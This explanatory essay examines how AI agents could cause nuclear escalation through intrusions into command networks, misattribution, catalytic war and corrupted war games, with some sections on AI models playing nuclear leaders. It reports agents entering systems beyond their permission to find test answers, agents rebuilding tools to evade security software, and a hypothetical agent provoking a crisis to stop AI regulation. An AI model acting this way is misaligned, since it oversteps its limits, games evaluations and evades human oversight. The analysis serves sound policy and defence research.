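### Could such a war cause human extinction?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND's researchers started from the hypothesis that AI does not pose a true extinction threat and looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They found no plausible scenario involving nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

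Michael Vermeer argues that even the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. A study he co-wrote also judged it unlikely that a single nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would kill everyone. To cause human extinction, an AI system would also need to have that objective, gain access to critical systems and obtain the power to make decisions.

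This conclusion is about extinction, and a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to that. Vermeer calls nuclear war a real, tangible concern in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The Sociable notes that the study considered each method mainly by itself, while accepting that a capable adversary might combine several. Scientists also disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

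RAND's requirement that the AI intend to cause extinction doesn't apply to nuclear war in general. An agent with no goal involving nuclear war could still contribute to one if it altered warning data to hide its presence, or because the data interfered with an unrelated task.

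## How could an AI intrusion be mistaken for an enemy attack?

An intruder in a nuclear network can be dangerous without altering any data, because spying looks much the same as preparing an attack. If the government that finds the intruder mistakes spying for preparation for an attack during a crisis, it may put its nuclear forces on alert, and its opponent will notice and wonder why. This is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because one side sees more threat in an act than the other intended.

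Scholars developed most of the theory with human hackers in mind and usually assumed that a government had ordered the intrusion. An AI agent might break in without such an order.

### Spying and preparing an attack look alike

A program hidden in a missile base's network might copy files today and delete them tomorrow, whereas a spy satellite can photograph the base but can't damage it. Working out what such a program can do takes time, as Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, and leaders in a crisis may have to decide sooner. Even if the defenders proved that the program could only copy files, the intruder could bring in something more harmful through the same security flaw until they found and fixed it.

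States also have good reason to break into an adversary's networks long before they intend to attack, which military planners call "operational preparation of the environment". *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how China and the United States might react to discovering such an intrusion, and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between them "cannot be dismissed".

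Even a state that is sure an intruder is only spying may worry about what the intruder has learned. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy because the enemy doesn't know where they are, and a command network may hold their locations. Acton notes that a state rarely learns whether its camouflage has worked unless someone attacks the missiles. But an intruder in the network is proof that at least some of the defences have failed.

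A state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has an incentive to use them first. Acton thinks it would more likely use a few, to frighten the enemy into backing down, than attempt an all-out strike. It might also only make threats or disperse its missiles, but this would still make nuclear use more likely later. He thinks the fear of being disarmed is already acute in China, Russia and Pakistan, and probably in North Korea.

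Russian experts disagree about how much to fear hackers. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that the command systems were isolated and probably not vulnerable. Another prominent Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they might paralyse the whole command system. The risk of inadvertent escalation depends more on which view the leaders believe than on which is correct.

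The United States is less worried about losing its whole arsenal. But if it found an intruder in its early-warning system during a war with Russia, it might wrongly conclude that Moscow wanted to weaken American missile defences, which use the warning data, before launching a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, US policy explicitly allowed for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

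A government could make the same mistake when there is no intruder. If it thinks it couldn't detect a skilled attack, it may suspect one without any evidence. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame hackers for a breakdown they would otherwise be blamed for themselves. In 2010, an equipment failure cut normal contact with 50 American missiles. The same failure would look far more sinister during a crisis, especially to officers who had recently read about intrusions by AI agents.

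### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for both nuclear and conventional missions. It gives a country fighting a conventional war a reason to attack systems that its opponent also needs for nuclear war. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that Chinese or Russian conventional strikes on such American systems, or American strikes on theirs, could start a nuclear escalation that nobody wanted.

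One danger, described above, is that a state can misread an attack on its early-warning systems. *Escalation through Entanglement* calls another danger the "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying some enemy weapons and intercepting the rest. If it is losing the satellites it needs for this, it may feel pressure to carry out this plan while it still can.

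Entanglement also gives an intruder more ways to reach nuclear systems by accident. Malicious software that a state aimed only at an enemy's conventional forces might spread into a nuclear network. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so even a state that tried to separate its nuclear and conventional networks would have points where they meet. The United States has not fully separated them.

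An AI agent could cross from non-nuclear military systems into nuclear ones more easily than a fixed program, because it can look for new routes. It might also cross without knowing it. An agent searching for satellite images has little way of knowing that the ground station it has entered also handles missile warnings, because militaries don't disclose this on their networks. The victim knows what the station does and may assume that the intruder knows too.

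Schneider (2026) argues that the structure of the network determines which danger is greater. An enemy has an incentive to attack if a few central computers process most of the information, whereas a complex, entangled network makes inadvertent escalation and accidental nuclear use more likely. Designers who add connections to avoid dependence on one central computer may also make the network harder to understand.

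### Why secret access weakens deterrence

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) gives another reason, based on how deterrence works, why an undiscovered intruder can be dangerous. Most weapons lose some of their value when the enemy learns about them, because the enemy can prepare. Nuclear missiles lose very little, since no defence can reliably stop them all. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases, so leaders on both sides could see roughly how much damage they would suffer in a war.

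An attacker that reveals its access to an enemy's computers will probably lose that access, because the enemy can then repair the flaw that allowed it. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but software fixes followed within weeks of its discovery. A state with secret access to its enemy's NC3 can therefore use it to fight, but can't easily use it to deter the enemy. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

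A simple version of the game of chicken shows why this matters. States A and B both want a territory worth 1. A state that backs down gets nothing. If B stands firm and A backs down, B gets the territory, but if both stand firm there is a war and B loses $L$. Let $q$ be the chance that A backs down. Standing firm is worthwhile for B if

$$q - (1-q)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

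Suppose $L$ is 9, so B will stand firm only if it thinks A is more than 90% likely to back down. B puts the chance at 95%, because A has so much to fear from B's missiles. But A has secretly found a way to stop B from launching them, so the real chance that A backs down is 20%. B stands firm, believing the risk of war is 5% when it is actually 80%. If B knew the truth, it would give way, but A can't tell B, because B would then fix the flaw and A would lose its advantage.

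The numbers are invented and real leaders have more than two choices, but the conclusion requires only that A's secret makes A bolder while B's estimate stays the same.

There is some evidence that states have wanted this kind of advantage. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing an American programme called CANOPY WING, which reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft. Gartzke and Lindsay think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added hacking to such plans, though they present this as an inference from a sketchy Cold War source.

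The danger depends on whether the victim notices the break-in and can repair it:

| | No real break-in | Real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices nothing | Deterrence works normally | War becomes more likely |
| Victim detects a break-in but can't fix it | The enemy can bluff, or the victim may strike first | The enemy can make demands, or the victim may strike first |
| Victim detects a break-in and fixes it | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

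Gartzke and Lindsay expect the most danger between unequal rivals, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger state has the skill to break into the other's systems and the weaker one may not notice. They also accept that a victim that learns of its weakness might compromise instead of escalating.

An agent that no government controls is an odd fit for this table. If it goes unnoticed and breaks nothing, no leader becomes bolder, because none knows about the access. The danger begins when someone discovers the intrusion. If the victim finds it first, it will probably blame its main enemy, and the result will be distrust at best. If the agent's home government finds it first, that government gains secret access it never sought. It would then have to choose between telling its rival, which would be honest but rather embarrassing, and keeping quiet about access its generals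 might find very useful.

### What players did with access to an enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study how people might react to break-ins at their nuclear command, because there is no public database of how governments react to them. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and universities, as well as in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, about 16% said they had nuclear expertise, and 15% said they had cyber expertise.

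Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the opening scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and sent in security forces. In the more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 types of action, and then answered survey questions.

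The researchers randomly gave teams one of four starting positions. Some had an "exploit", a means of breaking into the neighbour's NC3. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning that intelligence reported the neighbour could break into theirs. Others had both or neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical. In each case, the attack would probably work, would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and would be fairly hard to trace.

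| Team's position | Nuclear alert, opening scenario | Used the exploit, intense scenario | Used nuclear weapons, intense scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the opening scenario, but 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it. In the intense scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, though they had no information suggesting that their country had one. Many of these teams made it central to their strategy.

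These results go against the fear that a vulnerable state will rush to use its weapons before it loses them. Teams that had only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the intense scenario. Of the players on these teams, 60% in the opening scenario and 48% in the intense one said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

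The exploit had a more dangerous effect than the vulnerability. Players treated it as a quiet and not very provocative option, and it encouraged them to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means too. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the intense scenario included attacks on those forces, 39 planned to use an exploit. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players had read the same cautious wording about both, but their confidence in their own exploit outweighed their fear of the enemy's.

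Many vulnerable teams, however, tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. In the opening scenario, when the crisis was still fairly mild, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. If an AI agent acting on its own had then disrupted the team's communications, the commanders would have had standing orders to start a nuclear war.

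The experiment has limits. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% that used nuclear weapons was only around six teams. The teams had no live opponent to react to their moves. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit much more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme case would change behaviour.

More importantly, the players learned who could attack them from a calm briefing before they made any decisions. A real government might discover an unexplained intruder without warning, and not know how long it had been there or what it had done. The restraint that Schneider and colleagues found is good evidence that knowing about a weakness doesn't by itself make people turn to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do if they found an intruder in their systems.

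### When no government gave the order

Investigators usually attribute an intrusion by looking at the tools, the servers and who stood to gain. An AI agent makes all of these less useful. Many people can use the same model, particularly if anyone can download it, so recognising the model doesn't identify the operator. The servers may be rented, and Qu and colleagues describe a self-sustaining agent as one that treats each host computer as disposable. The motive could be hard to work out because an agent looking for data to finish a task has no demand to make, whereas a state that breaks in to coerce its enemy must eventually say what it wants.

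Investigators can also blame the wrong party when people carry out an intrusion, especially if the investigators are in a hurry. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Acton quotes the White House official Richard Clarke as saying that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States who had no connection with the crisis.

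Gartzke and Lindsay expected attribution during a crisis to be fairly easy because the context would leave few suspects, though they recognised that a mistake could have severe consequences. Their reasoning is sensible if only states can get into nuclear networks. Once AI agents can do so unprompted, as they already have with less protected systems, the actual intruder may not be among the suspects.

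If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese early-warning network during a dispute over Taiwan, China would see an American model and perhaps American servers. It would know that US intelligence agencies had tested Anthropic's Mythos on their own classified systems, and might reasonably suspect that they used such models on foreign systems too. The evidence would point to the United States even if nobody had tried to frame it.

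Washington would deny having ordered the intrusion, but a guilty government would do the same, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from the denial. To be convincing, the American government would have to offer evidence that a guilty one couldn't easily produce, such as the agent's full records. But it might not have them yet. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own models' intrusions in 2026, and a company asked about an agent during a crisis could honestly answer that it knew of nothing.

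States have also lost much of the trust they would need for such a denial to be believed. *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Russia's use of inexperienced and replaceable saboteurs in Europe. It also recounts Anthropic's finding that hackers linked to Russia had used Claude agents against Ukrainian and European targets. The agents checked whether security software had detected their tools and rebuilt any that it had. People still made important decisions about targets, but a victim watching the tools change by themselves could hardly tell. RUSI found no evidence that Russia uses autonomous agents to run a coordinated campaign testing NATO's reactions.

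An intrusion that nobody ordered is also harder to call off. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained to President Kennedy that it could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy expressed regret and promised to take precautions, and the crisis ended peacefully. He could make that promise because he commanded the air force. If a president promised to stop an AI agent that its developer couldn't find, and the intrusion continued, the other side would probably see this as proof of bad faith.

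If stray AI agents become common, an intruder in a military network is more likely to be one of them, so leaders may well become slower to suspect an enemy attack when the network is an ordinary one. They seem less likely to do so with NC3, where intrusions would presumably stay rare and leaders would have no series of harmless cases to compare them with. States preparing real attacks could also claim that their intrusions were the work of stray agents.

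### Could an AI agent be the third party in a catalytic war?

A catalytic war is a war between two states set off by a third party. During the Cold War, American strategists occasionally worried that China would fire nuclear weapons from submarines at one or both superpowers, hoping they would blame and destroy each other. Acton calls those fears "clearly absurd", since China would have gained nothing from an all-out nuclear war. He finds an accidental version more plausible today. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, and the United States could blame an intrusion on whichever of them it was fighting.

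*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) extended the theory to AI. The traditional objection is that few groups could obtain a nuclear weapon to start such a war. Johnson argued that they might not need one, because AI would make it easier to deceive the states that already have them. In one scenario from his summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a group attacks two rival states and makes each believe that the other did it. In another, someone floods social media with false satellite images of one state's mobile missiles on the move, and its rival attacks first.

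Johnson begins with a real case from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry said the report was false. The case shows that a crude fake can get a response from a senior official, but a tweet is far less serious than a launch order, and Israel could easily correct the report through ordinary channels.

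In all of Johnson's scenarios, people want the conflict and use AI to bring it about. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda proposes that the third party could be the AI itself. He has in mind an agent, or a group of agents, that pays for its own upkeep. Such an agent might not need to touch a nuclear system, because it could hire people, publish false information or attack ordinary networks.

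In one of Panda's scenarios, an agent poses online as a human analyst of a country's missile programme. It builds a good record, journalists cite it, and a rival country's intelligence service starts following it. During a crisis, it publishes invented but consistent evidence that the first country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's analysts believe the evidence because the agent has always been right, and their government raises its readiness. Panda admits that the scenario only works if the rival lacks equally capable AI to check the evidence.

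In another scenario, the agent has a clearer motive. Two nuclear states are trying to regulate advanced AI and the computers it runs on, and their plans threaten infrastructure the agent needs. The agent decides that a crisis between them would be useful, perhaps because it would end their cooperation. It attacks one of them and plants evidence against the other.

Panda also warns that even if the victim identifies the intruder as an AI agent, its leaders, under pressure and without conclusive evidence, might believe that their enemy controls it. This seems the most realistic of his concerns, because it doesn't require a clever plot. The agent could have entered the network to obtain computing power and have no interest in either country.

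### Why have earlier intrusions not led to war?

States have put up with many intrusions. After Russia's SolarWinds operation reached the department that builds American nuclear weapons, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology* reports that decades of research have found that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation. The Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion about the record but warned that more aggressive American policies could change the pattern.

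Restraint in cyberspace has some solid causes. Hackers struggle to do serious damage reliably, so victims are usually more angry than frightened. Spies would also rather keep good access than lose it by attacking. *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* adds that secrecy lets leaders ignore an intrusion, because the public doesn't know about it. This would often apply to an AI agent too, since a government that found one in its network could remove it and say nothing.

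Getting into NC3 undetected is also very hard. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate their rivals' systems, but stresses that doing so remotely is difficult in practice. An AI agent would face the same obstacles and might be caught in an outer network, where it would cause much less alarm.

But most of the intrusions on record happened in peacetime, and most were into systems that a state could manage without for a while. Lonergan makes an exception for a narrow set of conditions that arise because conventional and nuclear forces depend on each other. A crisis between nuclear states would bring these conditions together. Leaders would already think an attack possible, so an ambiguous discovery would worry them more. They might have only hours to identify the intruder when investigators needed weeks. If fighting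 had started, they could also be losing satellites and radars to conventional weapons, which would make a coordinated attack seem the obvious explanation.

According to War on the Rocks, the risk of accidental escalation is greatest where states see an advantage in moving first and fear underreacting more than overreacting. By that standard, a country with a small arsenal and a stronger enemy would be the most likely to mistake an AI intrusion for an enemy attack. The war game suggests that even such a country might not use nuclear weapons. But it could still put its forces on alert or delegate launch authority, and either step would make a later mistake more dangerous.

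How likely this is also depends on the agent's goals. An agent that deliberately set two states against each other would have to plan over a long period, predict how their leaders would react, and stay hidden, since discovery would give both states a common enemy. It would also have to choose this over safer options, such as renting computers in a country that wasn't planning to regulate them. A nuclear war would probably destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories, so an agent whose goals required it to keep running would have strong reasons to avoid one. It might still try to cause a small crisis and misjudge how far the crisis would escalate, as human leaders have done.

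There is no public evidence of an agent with goals like these. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were mostly looking for test answers or information for their work. That is enough for the accidental version of the argument, which requires an agent that is looking for something on a network, gives too little weight to the rule against entering it, and happens to be there when two nuclear states are close to war.

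## Why are war games and defence simulations a dangerous target?

An intruder in a war game could do harm even though it would control no weapons and see no live warnings. It could copy the real plans and figures in the game, change the game so that planners drew the wrong conclusions, or get someone outside the game to mistake an invented event for a real one. Spies have stolen war plans, and test data has set off a real missile alarm, but nobody has publicly documented a corrupted war game.

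### What a thief could learn

A war plan sets out what commanders intend to do. The records of a game based on that plan can also show where it fails, how senior officers respond when it does, and which weapons run out first. If the players were real officials, an enemy could learn which threats made them back down.

AI players could make such a theft more useful. An intruder who copied an AI player's model and instructions could play against it thousands of times, looking for moves that beat it. The intruder would learn about the software rather than the commanders, but the commanders may have trained against the same software.

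In the best-documented theft of this sort, hackers broke into the internal network of South Korea's armed forces in 2016 and took war plans rather than war games. The Defence Ministry dated the attack to 4 August and said malicious software had infected 3,200 computers, including one used by the defence minister, according to Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military* (2016). The military's cyber command did not cut the affected server off from the network until October. In December a ministry spokesman confirmed that confidential data had leaked and blamed North Korea, according to CNN's *South Korea blames North Korea for military intranet hack* (2016). North Korea denied involvement.

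Most of what people know about the stolen files comes from Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of the National Assembly's defence committee, who described them in October 2017. He said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes and that the ministry had not yet worked out what was in 182 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data*. The rest came to about 10,700 documents, as Gizmodo's *North Korea Reportedly Hacked US-South Korean War Plans* (2017) notes. They included OPLAN 5015, the latest joint plan with the United States for all-out war against North Korea, and OPLAN 3100, a plan for answering smaller attacks. Rhee also listed contingency plans for South Korea's special forces and information about power plants and important military sites.

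Accounts differ on how much of this the government has confirmed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* says South Korean officials confirmed the theft of more than 200 gigabytes. But WTKR's *North Korean hackers 'steal US-South Korea war plans'* (2017) reports that the ministry declined to comment on Rhee's account because the information was classified. The Pentagon would not discuss specifics and said it was confident in the security of its plans. The leak is therefore well established, but the amount and the names of the plans depend on Rhee, who said the ministry gave him this information. The government later sued the network's contractor and its antivirus supplier for 5 billion won and lost. Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* also mentions leaked operational documents.

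OPLAN 5015 reportedly contains procedures for "decapitating" the North Korean leadership. A government that reads its enemy's plan to kill its leaders has a strong reason to let someone else launch its nuclear weapons if those leaders die. The theft could therefore have made the peninsula more dangerous even if North Korea never used the plans in battle. South Korea also did not know which of its other secrets were in the 182 gigabytes.

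North Korean hackers have come closer to an actual war game since then. South Korean police found that from April 2022 Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, targeted employees of a South Korean company that operates war games (Lee, 2023). In January 2023 the group got malicious code onto one of the company's computers and gained remote access, according to Asia News Network (2023). The next month the company began sending staff to the simulation centre that South Korea and the United States use for their combined exercises.

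The police said the hackers obtained no military information. If so, this was a failed theft from a supplier, and nothing suggests that Kimsuky tried to alter a game. Still, the group evidently thought the company running the simulations was worth about nine months of effort.

### How armed forces use AI in war games now

Armed forces have started using AI to write, run and analyse their war games, which gives intruders more to attack. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives several examples from the autumn of 2026. In October the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. A month earlier, NATO staff from several countries had used an AI system to develop and coordinate the fictional events for an exercise. Australia has opened a Fleet Battle Lab that can run long virtual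 naval war games, though Eurasia Review does not specify AI's role in them.

STEADFAST DUEL 2026, a NATO exercise that ended in October, simulated a defence of the alliance and involved all 32 members and about 8,000 participants. Exercises this large need many invented reports, orders and news items, which AI can write quickly. Neither NATO nor the US Army reported that AI had caused any exercise material to leak into real operations.

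These examples mostly involve AI helping people to plan and to write scenarios. Researchers have gone further and let AI models make the decisions.

### What AI models did as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the invented countries had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader was willing to take risks. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a government's survival.

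On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from total surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. Payne described the options in words without numbering them, so the models had to judge which were more extreme.

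Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. Its opponent saw the action but had to guess whether it was deliberate.

In Payne's games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, but they rarely launched a strategic nuclear attack. Conflicts between two credible players escalated faster, although many theorists would expect a crisis to be safer when each side believes the other's threats.

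The models' success depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all of its open-ended games against the other models, but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. When those two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and GPT-5.2 won all three with a deadline. Payne describes one model as apparently passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. From these results, that model must be GPT-5.2.

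Three games with deadlines and three without is a small sample, and the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The models are also well behind the best ones at the end of 2026. But other researchers have found that AI players are sensitive to how a crisis is described. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models facing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts and changed their behaviour a lot when the framing changed. Eurasia Review mentions preliminary experiments from 2026 in which AI players sometimes avoided war until the researchers changed one of the game's objectives.

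An officer who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it would act under pressure. Payne thinks AI simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided people first compare the models' behaviour with what they know about human reasoning.

### How someone could corrupt a simulation

The simplest way to corrupt a simulation is to change a number. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles, the defender fires $s$ interceptors at each one, and each interceptor has a probability $p$ of hitting, independently of the others. The expected number of missiles that get through is

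$$100\,(1-p)^s.$$

In a simulated attack by 100 missiles, with two interceptors fired at each, an average of four missiles get through if each interceptor independently has a probability $p = 0.8$ of hitting. With $p = 0.9$, only one does. An intruder who changed 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the simulated number of missiles getting through by three quarters. Both values are believable, and most people using the simulation could not tell which was right. A government that trusted the higher one might buy too few interceptors or take bigger risks in a crisis, and might not discover its mistake until a real attack.

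Armed forces can check some of their numbers against tests and past wars, but they can't do this for a large nuclear war because nobody has fought one. Planners depend on simulation most for this kind of war.

Tampering with an AI player could be harder still to notice, because even an untouched model behaves in ways its users don't expect. Suppose a model that never uses nuclear weapons starts using them in 15% of games after an intruder alters it. In 20 games, the chance of seeing this at least once is about 96%, and a single case would be enough to raise suspicion. Now suppose the original model already used nuclear weapons in 20% of games, and the alteration raises this to 35%. The expected number in 20 games rises from four to seven. But the original model would produce seven or more about 9% of the time by chance, so a planner who saw seven could easily put it down to luck. (These rates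 are invented, not Payne's.)

The intruder might be able to change the result of a game without touching the model. If a deadline can turn a losing player into a winning one, adding a sentence about a deadline to the scenario might be enough, and checking the model's files would not reveal the change. The intruder could also replace a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, as Payne's program did to imitate accidents. A record of both the chosen action and the one carried out would reveal the substitution, unless the intruder could edit the record too.

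Simple games might help detect changes in a model's behaviour. In an earlier study that Payne describes, he and a colleague looked at nearly 32,000 decisions by AI models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Models from different companies had distinct and consistent styles. Armed forces could run thousands of these short games and look for changes in a model's style. However, they would need to start again whenever they installed a new model, and a change that affected only nuclear crises might not show up.

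An AI player could corrupt a war game from inside, although a hostile state is the more obvious suspect in this kind of attack. If an agent broke into the umpire's files to win, the game would produce a false result, and people using that result might conclude that the agent's strategy was brilliant.

### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD and at command centers in the Pentagon and Maryland showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive notes that the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

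Software running as part of a test had simulated the attack, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's staff had been testing software on the same computers that processed real warnings. They knew this was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but did not get the money for one. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion to say that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, as newspapers reported and many writers still repeat. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

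In the White House document *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's detailed explanation of the incident to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, for the president to read. According to Brown, the officers on duty could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the normal checks. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected nothing.

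The officers could make this comparison because the satellites sent their data directly to every major command post as well as through NORAD's computers. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that each post therefore had two separate displays of a submarine attack. The test had contaminated only the display from NORAD.

Brown told President Carter that the officers had correctly judged in less than six minutes that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to say it was confident no attack was under way. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

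Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the officers involved. The later writers may have confused the alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines. The National Security Archive seems to have made a similar mistake when it placed a 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski in November 1979. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits much better because the June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. and the November alarm began near 9 a.m.

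The Soviet Union learned of the alarm from the American press, if not earlier. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought gratuitously insulting. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert in an account for NATO allies. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, there was no earlier alert. If the American government could give its allies a wrong explanation nearly three weeks later, a rival would have been unwise to rely on what it heard in the first hour.

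Brown assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases within four months in which test data passed for real data. On 5 March 1980, during a test of a radar that was not yet in service, a computer classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during another test. Officers recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted, partly because a general was supervising each test and everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice.

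The Air Force finally spent $16 million to move its testing to a separate site with its own copy of the warning computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. GAO also judged that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 had nearly caused an international crisis. GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

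Brown found the incident reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden a computer's mistake. The checks did work, because the officers had a source of information that the test could not affect. Even so, aircraft took off before anyone had finished checking.

### How an exercise report could lose its label

An invented report could now reach an officer by a less visible route. Eurasia Review outlines a hypothetical example, but nobody has reported a real case.

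A missile strike invented for a multinational exercise could be mistaken for a real one. Suppose one AI assistant summarises the report of the strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and the note that this is an exercise is lost in the process. A third assistant, searching for background on a real situation, finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The officer who receives all three documents sees what look like three confirmations, but all of them are based on the same invented strike.

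Some arithmetic shows how misleading this could be. Let $p$ be the officer's initial estimate that there has been a real strike, and suppose a report of a strike is $L$ times as likely to appear if the strike is real as if it is not. After $k$ independent reports, the officer should put the probability at

$$\frac{pL^k}{pL^k + 1 - p}.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $L$ is 10, three independent reports raise the probability to about 50%. Three versions of one report count as a single report and raise it to only about 1%. Mistaking the versions for independent reports would by itself make an officer about fifty times too confident.

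Even occasional loss of labels can matter. Suppose an exercise generates 1,000 invented reports, each report passes through three AI summaries, and each summary keeps the label 99% of the time. About 30 reports would lose their labels. Most would do no harm, because nobody would act on them or because they would obviously be fictional. Exercises often use made-up names for the two sides, such as Blue and Orange. But an AI assistant might replace "Orange" with the country it stood for to make a summary clearer, removing the last sign that the report was fictional.

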